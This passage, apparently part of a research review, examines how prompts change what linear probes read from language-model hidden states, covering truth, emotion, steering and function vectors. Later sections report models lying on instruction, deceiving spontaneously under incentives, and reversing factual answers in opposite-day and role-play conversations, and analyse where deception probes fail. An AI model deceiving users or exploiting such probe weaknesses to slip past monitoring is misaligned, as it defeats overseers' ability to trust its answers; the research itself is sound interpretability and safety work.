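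1. Run the model with the question "find the vehicle", and replace the hidden states at the last two tokens, at one layer, with those from a "find the fruit" run.
2. Replace the violin's hidden states, at every layer, with those from a run that asked for a musical instrument. In that run, the violin was the match.
3. Replace the hidden states of every other item with those from runs where that item was not the match.

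The violin is now the only item that could be marked as a match. If the model works out the answer at the end, it should choose the apple or the bus. But the model consistently chose the planted item when the replacement in step 1 was in the early or middle layers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the question after the list, the planted item had little influence, as expected.

This is direct evidence that an instruction can change how a model processes a text. The same word in the same list had different hidden states depending on the question before it, and the model used that difference to answer.

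This result is compatible with the stable probe accuracy that Waldis and colleagues found. Their instructions only requested a judgment, so the correct label was the same with or without the instruction, whereas in the list experiment the label changes with the question. A model can encode grammar in the text tokens whatever the prompt asks and also add the result of a specific comparison when the question comes first. Their title, *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, is therefore too broad. Their data show that a retrained linear probe did not recover these five judgments from the text much more easily when the prompt asked for them.

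In the essay example, the assignment resembles the question about the list. If it comes before the essay, the model can compare each sentence with it and store the result in the essay's hidden states. An experiment that removes the assignment should therefore include a label such as relevance, which is most likely to show an effect at the text tokens. Probe results for a label such as spelling could stay the same even if the assignment changed much else in the hidden states.

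### The same word in four contexts

The surrounding prompt can also change how a model represents words relative to one another. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states with behavior for 5,000 common English nouns in eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Schiekiera and colleagues measured the model's behavior with two word games. In the forced-choice game, the model picked the two words most related to a given word from a list of 16. In the free-association game, it named five words that came to mind. Two words count as similar in behavior if they led to similar responses, and as similar internally if their hidden states have a high cosine similarity. The researchers then correlated the two kinds of similarity across 500,000 pairs of words.

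They took each word's hidden states from four contexts: 50 ordinary sentences from the web, with the hidden states averaged; the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"; the forced-choice prompt without its list of options; and the free-association prompt. The table shows the correlations, averaged over layers and models. For comparison, the last column uses FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors unrelated to the models' behavior.

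| Source of the hidden states | Forced choice | Free association | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary sentences | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Meaning question | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Forced-choice prompt | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Free-association prompt | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The hidden states matched behavior more closely with each of the three prompts than with the ordinary sentences. The prompts also moved the best match with forced-choice behavior much earlier, from about 72% of the way through the layers to about 30%. Someone who looked only at early layers and ordinary sentences would have concluded that the hidden states were much less related to behavior.

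But the task described in the prompt made no difference. Hidden states from the free-association prompt matched forced-choice behavior just as well as those from the forced-choice prompt. The match with FastText also rose. So the prompts probably produced a cleaner representation of the word's general meaning, rather than preparing it for a particular task.

The ordinary sentences are also a poor no-instruction condition. Each prompt put the same words before every noun, whereas the sentence condition averaged over 50 different beginnings for each noun. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that this average mixes different senses and topics. A fairer comparison would use one fixed phrase that makes no request, such as "This is a", which they put before each noun to get word vectors from BERT. Doing the same in the eight main models would have helped to separate the effect of a request from the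 effect of a fixed context.

The advantage of the meaning question holds for the overall arrangement of the words but not for each word's closest neighbours. Schiekiera and colleagues checked how many of a word's 200 nearest neighbours in the hidden states were also among its 200 nearest neighbours in forced-choice behavior. The two game prompts again did best, with about 30% overlap, but the meaning question did worst, at 26%, below the ordinary sentences.

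Before computing the similarities, they subtracted the average hidden state of all the words in each context, a sensible step for their purpose because a large component shared by every word would otherwise dominate the cosine similarities. In a related analysis, which predicted the internal similarity of unseen words from behavior and other measures, leaving out this step reduced the share of variance explained from 0.587 to 0.503. But the resulting similarities, like CKA, aren't affected by a constant shift or a rotation, so they can't show whether a probe trained on words in ordinary sentences would still work on the same words inside a prompt.

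## Results when the probe reads the last token

An instruction that only requests a judgment has little effect on what a retrained probe can recover from the text's own tokens. The prompt has larger effects when the probe reads the last token of the input, as it does in many studies.

Probing the last token is convenient because that token can attend to everything before it and gives one vector per input, however long the text. It also tends to work well. *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) cites an earlier study that probed each of the last five tokens for emotion and got its best results at the last one.

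But the last token also reflects the answer the model is about to give. In the essay scorer, it might encode that the essay is well organised, that the task is to give a score from 1 to 6, and that the next word will probably be "4". A probe that predicts the human grade could be using any of these.

### How much of the answer is already there

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested how much of a reply a probe can predict before the model writes it. They saved the hidden states at the end of a prompt, let the model write its full reply, and trained a small neural network to predict properties of the reply from those states. They discarded replies that revealed the property at once. For example, when the task was to continue a story with a new animal, they dropped replies that named the animal in the first two words. For multiple-choice questions,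 they required the model to explain before choosing.

The probes beat chance on all six properties: the reply's length, its number of reasoning steps, the animal, the option chosen, whether that option was correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement matched the facts. They also worked on a second dataset for each task, though less accurately. Length and reasoning steps were easiest to predict from the middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option from later ones. These experiments date from early 2025 and mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

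Some of the results that Dong and colleagues call planning have a simpler explanation. Hard questions tend to get longer and less accurate answers, so a probe that detects difficulty could predict length and accuracy even if the model had no plan. Dong and colleagues also added hidden states from partway through replies to their datasets, so the scores may not reflect the end of the prompt alone. They did not test whether the information they recovered influences what the model writes.

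The result still matters for an essay probe because the last token of the input may already predict the grade, even if the model has to explain its reasoning before giving it.

### True and false statements, with and without a question

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones in four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Some statements were simple facts ("The city of Paris is in France."), including negated and combined versions. Others stated how many cities in a list are in a certain country, and the rest were calculations with one to three operations ("37 + 15 = 52."). The models received each statement either on its own or between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:".

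Most of the detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For simple facts, the probe trained on bare statements and the one trained with the question had almost perpendicular directions. For counting and arithmetic, the two directions were also far apart in the early and middle layers but became more similar in the last layers. Probes trained with differently worded instructions, such as "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?", had closely aligned directions. Noël found much less agreement between wordings, perhaps because his wordings differed more in meaning.

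Poulis and colleagues then applied the probes trained on bare statements to statements with the question.

- **Arithmetic:** AUROC fell but did not collapse. The largest drop was for one-operation calculations at layer 12, where the probe scored only about 0.65 even on bare statements.
- **Simple facts and their negations:** AUROC fell sharply, but only at certain layers.
- **Counting:** AUROC was consistently much lower.

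These falls in AUROC mean that the question changed how the probes ranked the statements and did not merely shift their scores.

The question also made probes transfer better from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, probes trained on one-operation calculations had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on facts when both were bare, and 1.0 when both came with an instruction. Probes trained on two-operation calculations improved more, from weak transfer to 0.96. Probes trained on three-operation calculations showed the same pattern except with "Is the following correct?", where the probe reached only 0.59 on its own task. In the Gemma models, transfer improved most clearly from counting to simple facts.

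The instruction may lead the model to represent the truth of calculations and facts more similarly. But it also gives both tasks the same possible answers, so a probe trained on calculations could instead be detecting that the model is about to output "yes", which would work equally well for facts. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

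### The question, the extra words and the answer cue

The bare statement ends in a full stop and the version with the question ends in a colon, so the probes read different tokens. Poulis and colleagues ran several controls to find out what caused the change in direction.

| Input | Probe direction compared with the bare statement's | Transfer from arithmetic to facts |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" + statement + "Answer:" | Very different | Better than bare |
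| The same, ending in "Answer." | Very different | Not reported |
| "Is the following correct?" + statement | Closely aligned | Not reported |
| "Green table running bright." + statement + "Answer:" | Different, but less so | Like bare |
| "Read the following sentence." + statement + "Answer:" | Different, but less so | Like bare |

Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference, but removing the word "Answer" brought the probe's direction back close to the one for the bare statement, even though the last token, now the statement's own full stop, could still attend to the question. This fits the stability that Waldis and colleagues found at text tokens. Poulis and colleagues conclude that instructions change the geometry of truth probes. Their control supports the narrower claim that the question changed the direction substantially only when an answer cue followed the statement.

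The nonsense prefix shows that part of the change doesn't depend on a request for a judgment. That part could come from the cue or from the extra words. The controls did not include a version with the statement and "Answer:" but no prefix, which would have separated these two causes. The improvement in transfer is better evidence that the instruction's meaning matters, since neither control prefix produced it.

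### Why a low cosine is weak evidence

Two probes can have very different directions even if the class means are the same. Suppose true statements average (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), with or without an instruction. Without the instruction, the standard deviation within each class is 0.1 for the first coordinate and 0.3 for the second. With the instruction, the two values swap.

The best linear classifier gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate. Its weights are proportional to (9, 1) without the instruction and (1, 9) with it. The cosine between them is

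(9 × 1 + 1 × 9) / (9² + 1²) = 18/82 = 0.22

This is an angle of 77 degrees, yet each probe still works almost perfectly in the other condition. Its average scores for true and false statements are more than seven standard deviations apart.

Real hidden states leave even more room for such differences. Poulis and colleagues trained their simple-fact probes on 1,116 statements, and each hidden state had 4,096 coordinates, so many different directions could separate the training data perfectly. Their instructed probes agreed closely with each other, which suggests that chance in training was not the main cause of the low cosines, but a low cosine does not show that the old probe would fail.

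A transfer test measures that directly, and its results don't always match the cosine similarity between directions. In Poulis and colleagues' results, the directions for simple facts were nearly perpendicular, but accuracy dropped only at certain layers. On the counting tasks, accuracy dropped sharply at all layers, even though the directions were more similar in the last ones.

Comparing the scores of retrained probes can also be misleading. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt and tested last-token probes on trials involving instructions to lie, which the probes' training data did not include. A single probe, trained under another system prompt and left unchanged, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 across the variants, so the information was still recoverable. Probes retrained for each variant scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on the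 same trials, which on its own could suggest that some prompts had reversed the representation. For one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both had been perfect on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. Retraining had found a different direction that fit the training examples equally well.

### Preceding sentences that should not matter

Truth probes can also react to preceding text that contains no request. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise before a hypothesis, such as "Four children are playing in some water" before "The children are wet". They made two versions of each input, one ending with the hypothesis labelled "correct" and the other with it labelled "incorrect". The probes used the hidden states at that last word in both versions to estimate the probability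 that the hypothesis was true.

Relevant premises shifted the probes' probabilities in the right direction. In Llama-2-7B, one probe trained on science questions without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 when no premise came before them. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones.

Schouten and colleagues then replaced the premises with unrelated ones or with random characters, and measured

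|p(irrelevant premise) − p(no premise)| / |p(real premise) − p(no premise)|

A score of 0 means that the irrelevant premise had no effect, and 1 means that it moved the probability as far as the real premise did. The same probe scored 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for random characters. These scores may be somewhat inflated because the ratio becomes very large when the real premise has almost no effect, although Schouten and colleagues trimmed extreme values before averaging.

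A similar probe trained on inputs with premises did better, at 0.58 and 0.52, but its predictions still changed in response to text that could not affect whether the hypothesis was true. If adding an assignment before an essay changes the predictions of a probe trained on essays alone, adding random text of the same length might change them just as much.

Schouten and colleagues also tested causation in Llama-2-13B. When they shifted the hidden states of premises towards "false" along a probe's direction, the probability of the hypotheses those premises supported fell by at most about 10 percentage points. A sentence's position along the truth direction therefore partly determines the positions of later sentences.

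These models are old, and the input included the answer word, so the models did not have to produce it. The results show how context affects a truth probe, but not how a request to judge the statement would affect it.

### Emotion at different layers

Maheswaran and Desarkar wanted to explain why one earlier study found emotion in a model's early layers and another found it in the middle layers. They trained linear probes at the last token under four conditions: no instruction, a short request to identify the emotion, a longer version of that request, and a request with two solved examples. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for two of their datasets in Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31.

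| Prompt | Tweets, layer 3 | Tweets, layer 25 | Scenarios, layer 3 | Scenarios, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 57 | 52 | 89 | 97 |
| Short instruction | 57 | 81 | 76 | 96 |
| Long instruction | 56 | 54 | 87 | 96 |
| Instruction and examples | 56 | 78 | 75 | 96 |

The tweets have labels derived from their hashtags, and always guessing the most common emotion would be right 35% of the time. Without an instruction, accuracy on the tweets peaked in the early layers and then declined slightly, whereas with the short instruction it kept rising until late in the network. A researcher could therefore conclude that the model represents emotion in its early layers or its late ones, depending on the prompt. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that a model keeps information about emotion in its later layers when predicting the next word requires it, and may otherwise replace it with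 information that is more useful for continuing the text.

By contrast, late-layer probes did well under every prompt on the scenarios, which a language model wrote to evoke particular emotions. The short instruction lowered accuracy only in the early layers. The model represents an emotion without being asked to when the text expresses it this clearly.

Maheswaran and Desarkar included the long instruction to check whether the examples helped only by making the prompt longer, and the results show that they did not. The long instruction is still the most puzzling condition, because it also includes a request for the emotion, yet on the tweets it did hardly better than no instruction and 27 points worse than the short one.

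The answer cue may explain this. As printed, the long instruction ends with the text, and Poulis and colleagues found that a question without an answer cue barely changed the probe's direction. The prompt with examples ends in "Answer:" and gave much higher accuracy. The short instruction doesn't fit this explanation, because its printed version has no cue either, but the actual runs may have included one. On the scenarios, its accuracy at layer 0 was 31%, closer to the 25% for the prompt with examples than to the 46% for the long instruction. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by running both instructions with and without "Answer:".

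### Minimal and detailed prompts

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten detailed ones for each dataset. For film reviews, a minimal prompt might be the review followed by "All in all, the film was". A detailed prompt began with the task and the permitted labels, followed by the review and the cue "Sentiment:".

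A classifier was trained on each layer's output to predict the correct label. The type of prompt made little difference to accuracy when the label was the sentiment of a film review or the topic of a news article. On a dataset with seven emotions, the detailed prompts gave higher and more consistent accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was about 10% lower with the minimal prompts and varied much more between wordings.

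For film reviews, both types of prompt prepare the model for much the same answer, because "All in all, the film was" also leads it to judge the film. The small difference between them therefore doesn't show that a request has no effect. In the multiple-choice tasks, the label is the letter of the correct option, which the model has to work out. The detailed prompts included an instruction to reply with only a letter, while some of the minimal ones ended in phrases such as "Everything points to", which could lead to an answer in words. Pecher and colleagues do not say which token the classifiers read, but if it was the last one, part of the gap may come from whether the model was about to write a letter.

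Their classifiers were also nonlinear, although they call the method linear probing, so their results do not show that a linear probe would find the same information. They first tried ridge regression, which did worse than chance in the later layers. They took this as a sign that the labels were no longer linearly readable there. That seems unlikely to be true in general, because Maheswaran and Desarkar's logistic regressions worked well up to the last layer of the instruction-tuned version of one of the same models. The problem may have been ridge regression itself, which is poorly suited to predicting classes.

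### Isolating the instruction's contribution

Another way to study an instruction is to measure what it adds to the hidden state. For text i, subtract the last token's hidden state without the instruction from the one with it:

d_i = h_i(with) − h_i(without)

Averaging d_i over many texts gives a difference vector, d̄. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) computed such vectors for instructions about format, length and word choice, such as "Format the output as JSON". It then scaled each vector and added it at one layer while the model answered new requests. If the model followed an instruction that was not in its prompt, the vector must have carried some of that instruction's effect.

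Without a written instruction, four models with up to 9 billion parameters met the format requirements about 10% of the time, by accident. Adding the vector raised this to about 30%. With the written instruction, they succeeded 60% to 90% of the time, so the vector reproduced only part of the instruction's effect. It worked poorly when the required behavior varied between requests, such as ending on a particular sentence, because averaging removes such details.

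The vectors also show that the last token mixes different kinds of information. Stolfo and colleagues checked which words each vector made more likely. The JSON vector raised the probability of an opening brace, which is how a JSON answer begins. The vector for answering in Urdu raised the probability of "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are associated with Urdu but aren't Urdu words. The vector for avoiding a word made that word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues subtracted the vector for including the word instead.

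A retrained linear probe, like the one in Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy's experiment, can offset anything that the instruction adds equally to every text, so only each text's departure from the average difference, d_i − d̄, can change how well the probe predicts essay grades. Subtracting d̄ from every hidden state can correct the threshold of a transferred probe, but it doesn't remove the instruction's effect on how the model processed each essay. The average also includes any effect of the input's extra length or different final words, unless the researcher computes it against matched filler.

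#### Function vectors

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built a more selective vector from individual attention heads, using simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They took an earlier method for prompts with solved examples and adapted it to prompts with written instructions, in three steps.

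1. Run the model with the instruction, keep the inputs it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Replace the instruction with uninformative text. Then set one head at a time to its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Add up the averages of the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks. The sum is the function vector for that task.

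The uninformative text was a random sequence of tokens, a passage of ordinary prose or an instruction for another task, with roughly the same length and probability as the original. This makes it less likely that heads were selected just because extra words were present.

Davidson and colleagues added the vector to the hidden states a third of the way through the layers while the model processed a question with no instruction. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, apparently because that depth was wrong for it.

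They also built function vectors from solved examples of the same tasks. If a model represented a task the same way regardless of how it was presented, both methods should have selected mostly the same heads. The two methods shared only 7 of their 20 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, but in some cases adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so the small overlap in heads is clearer evidence than this improvement that the two vectors carry different information.

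Deleting the instruction but keeping solved examples is therefore a poor way to remove the task from a prompt. If a researcher deletes "score this essay" but leaves two graded essays, the last token's representation can still encode the scoring task, partly through different attention heads than the instruction would use.

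## Results when the instruction asks for lies, reversals or a role

Unlike a simple request for a judgment, an instruction to lie, reverse every answer or play a character changes which answer the model should give, even though the text stays the same. "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is still true after the instruction "assess this statement incorrectly", but the model should now reply "False". In the essay example, the instruction might be to give the best essays a 1 and the worst a 6.

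Instructions to lie, reverse answers or play a role are the hardest cases for a probing study, because under an ordinary prompt the truth and the expected answer have the same label. A probe trained with such a prompt could be detecting either, and you can't tell which from its accuracy under that prompt.

### When truth and the expected answer share a label

Jayabahu built a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it, claiming to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe at the last token can't succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

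With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always equal. Training a truth probe on ally trials is therefore the same computation as training an expected-answer probe. With a rival, the two labels are opposites. A pair of trials in the right order for one label is in the wrong order for the other, so

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu told Gemma-2-9B in the system prompt to deceive rivals. A probe trained on ally trials scored 0.015 for the truth on rival trials, and so 0.985 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

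The comparison shows that the bit was still linearly readable, but not how much of the gain came from separating the labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, some of them from rival trials. The probe can't have worked by adding up the expected answer and the user's role, because no weighted sum of those two gives the right bit in all four combinations.

The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have recovered a copy of that number rather than a judgment about truth. A probe trained on ally trials also doesn't always follow the expected answer. Jayabahu used rewards to train other models to play the game, and two of them learned to give every rival the same bit. In those models, the ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 at predicting the true bit.

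### Truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label factual statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. The neutral prompt began "You are an AI assistant". The truthful prompt described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment, and the deceptive prompt described a dishonest assistant and asked for an incorrect one.

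Long and colleagues probed two models, both of which usually followed the instruction to lie. On simple statements without negation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 97% of the time under the neutral prompt and 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 98% and 16%. Two other models they tested lied less often. Under the deceptive prompt, Mistral-7B still answered correctly 92% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 60%, although Long and colleagues write that all the models they tested readily follow deceptive instructions.

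The probes used the last token before the answer to predict the answer that the instruction called for. The table shows the accuracy of a method that fits two directions, one for the label and one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

| Model and layer | Truthful | Neutral | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 8 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 52.5 |
| Llama, layer 12 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
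| Llama, layer 16 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 79.2 |
| Llama, layer 32 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 77.9 |
| Gemma, layer 12 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma, layer 21 | 82.5 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, layer 32 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 74.6 |

Accuracy is near chance in the early layers under all three prompts, then rises at about the same depth for each. The deceptive prompt clearly lowers accuracy only in the later layers.

Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and reverses its answer late in the network, because "a single mid-layer hyper-plane" predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. Their method doesn't support this, because they trained a separate probe for each prompt. Retraining hides a complete reversal, as with the swapped "yes" and "no" labels in the experiments by Waldis and colleagues. And if one fixed probe did predict the instructed answer under all three prompts, its predictions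 would reflect the instruction rather than the facts.

The table supports the first half of their conclusion. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one with 79% accuracy also predicts the other with 79% accuracy once its sign is reversed. The truth is therefore about as readable when the model is told to lie as when it isn't, at least until the last layers. A replication in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a stronger signal. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a truth direction separated true from false statements under the deceptive instruction with an AUROC of 0.98.

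Training a probe under the truthful prompt and testing it under the deceptive one would show whether the model also encodes the truth in the same place under both. An AUROC near 1 would mean that the probe follows the truth, and one near 0 that it follows the expected answer.

Long and colleagues also measured how much each prompt changed the model's hidden states. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands, and averaged the features over all statements. The averages for the truthful and neutral prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer. The similarity between the truthful and deceptive averages dropped sharply at layers 10 to 16 of the Llama model.

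They interpret the drop as a change in how the model represents truth. But averaging over true and false statements mostly cancels the difference between them and keeps what they share, including any trace of the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the prompt. The drop may therefore come from those words. A prompt that used them but still asked for correct answers would help separate the two explanations.

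### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed probe after changing the instructions. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and added "Yes" and "No" to each in turn. A logistic regression then predicted from the hidden state at the answer word whether that answer was factual. Because they supplied both answers, they could measure how the model represented an answer it would not have given itself.

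They summarise the results with a margin score. Let φ(q, a) be the probe's output, before the sigmoid, for answer a to question q. Then

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

If the factual answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 5, so a constant shift can't make the margin negative. A general preference for "Yes" can't either, because "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. A negative margin means that, on the whole, the probe now scores false answers higher than factual ones.

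The user then announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. In scripted replies, the model agreed and answered two example questions wrongly. The margin shrank substantially after the announcement and became negative after the examples. The model's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

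Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this probe had learned something closer to "the right way to respond" than to "factual", so they retrained it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always using the factual answer as the label. This is the same remedy as training on both allies and rivals.

#### Later conversations

They tested the new probe on two scripted conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. At each turn, they measured the margin for general science questions and for questions about the conversation's topic.

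The margin for science questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative in both conversations. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
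| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The reversal appeared in nearly every layer where the probe worked, starting about a third of the way through the network. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Holding the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself gave similar results, so the reversal didn't depend on who had written the conversation.

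Stories had much less effect when the conversation presented them as fiction. After the model had supposedly written a story about a civilization inside the sun, the margin for questions about that topic hardly changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed the margin somewhat more, but far less than the conversation in which the model spoke as a conscious being. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin moved back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

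#### Did the representation of truth change?

The conversation may have changed what the model represents as true. The probe had been trained to ignore a reversal of the answers, and it had not simply stopped functioning, because it still worked on science questions in the same conversation.

The other reading is that the probe never tracked truth alone. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the representations adapt to the part the model is playing. If so, the probe may track what the current character believes. The opposite-day examples would not have separated the character's beliefs from the facts, because somebody playing opposite day still believes that the sun is larger than the Earth and only says otherwise.

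| Situation | Does the expected answer match the facts? | Does the character's belief match the facts? | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Yes | Yes | Follows the facts |
| Opposite day | No | Yes | Trained to follow the facts |
| Science question after the chakra role-play | Yes | Yes | Follows the facts |
| Chakra question after the chakra role-play | No | No | Reversed |

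A probe for the character's beliefs would produce every result in the last column, and so would a probe for truth in a model whose representation of truth had changed on one topic. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to train a probe on examples in which the character's beliefs are false.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested a simple version of this. Their system prompt described a character called Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 and whose reply may or may not match that belief. The researchers then supplied both answers. In Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used, a probe trained on true and false statements in chat format had an AUROC of 0.000, ranking every answer that matched the character's belief above every correct one.

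They then added training examples in which the system prompt forces a wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is "Yes". The resulting probe scored 0.999 on the same test. So these examples were enough to stop the probe from following a belief that the prompt only attributed to a character, although none of them involved characters with false beliefs.

The same probe also did well when the true and false answers both followed a role prompt, such as the flat-earther's. Its average AUROC was 0.900 in Gemma 3 27B, 0.976 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.988 in Gemma 4 31B. The lowest AUROC was 0.693, for Gemma 3 27B playing a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

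These results make it less likely that a role always reverses a model's representation of the facts, but they don't explain why the probe in the chakra conversation reversed despite similar training. Here, a single sentence set each role instead of a long conversation, the probe used the marker that ends the model's turn instead of the word "Yes" or "No", and the training data were different. Running both probes on the same conversations would show which difference matters.

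### Historical characters

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found that a role changes what a model says more than it changes a truth probe's output. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they took statements that are false today and compared those the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with those the character would have rejected.

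A truth probe was trained without any role in the prompt and applied unchanged at the final token of each statement. The system prompt did change the model's behavior, since the model identified itself as the character in every test. Yet the probe's output for the character's false beliefs moved little towards "true".

The role prompt did have a smaller effect, though. For all 15 characters, it raised the scores of false statements the character would have accepted, relative to those the character would have rejected. The two sets were matched for topic, so topic doesn't explain this change. Unrelated facts placed in the context did not produce it either.

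Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the statements appeared in the user's message, so the model might not have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn. The position of the statements therefore probably doesn't explain the contrast with the chakra conversation, where the model had already defended such claims for several turns.

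### What deception probes learn from their training prompts

Natarajan and colleagues trained deception probes on pairs of honest and deceptive system prompts. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the facts in the statements explained 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0% and the facts 4.5%.

This is unsurprising given how the probes were trained. The inputs left out the last five tokens of every statement, so the probe received "The blue whale is the…" without the words that would make it true or false. Only the system prompt determined the label, so changing the prompts changed what the probe had to detect. The percentages also depend on how much each factor varied. The prompts ranged from white lies to forgery, while the statements were all simple facts and the layers were 20, 25 and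 31.

The prompt pair had a large effect on some tests. The usual pair describes an honest and a deceptive person. On questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned, this pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, while a pair about lying under pressure gave 0.697. Across ten datasets, the usual pair averaged 0.689, and the best pair for each dataset averaged 0.797. The 0.797 average is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pairs using the test results. A single pair chosen on separate data averaged 0.721.

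An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests that the usual pair trains a probe to detect departures from the expected answer. The model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and it answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The usual probe classified the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies classified it as honest. They suggest that the usual probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

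#### Lies with and without an instruction

A model can also deceive without being instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed case, the system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous case, the system prompt gave the model only an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the response was deceptive. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive responses.

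| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response | Instructed, response | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.934 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, response | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.530 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.980 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception scored 0.893 on spontaneous deception. Part of this gap arises because spontaneous deception was harder to detect, even for probes trained on it. The transferred probes achieved 98% and 96%, respectively, of the scores of probes trained on the kind of deception being tested.

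The gap was larger when probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on spontaneous deception correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Probes trained on instructed deception correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. But they also correctly classified 99.5% of the honest responses, so they classified most responses as honest. Part of their failure could therefore come from misplaced thresholds rather than missing information.

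The last row of the table shows that, without an instruction to lie, a probe at the last prompt token could hardly predict whether the response would be deceptive. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were also nearly perpendicular at that token, with cosine similarities of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, compared with 0.52 and 0.44 over the response tokens. A probe trained on instructed deception at the last prompt token may mostly be detecting the instruction, although its score of 0.893 on spontaneous responses shows that it also learned something more general.

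#### Chat format and the choice of tokens

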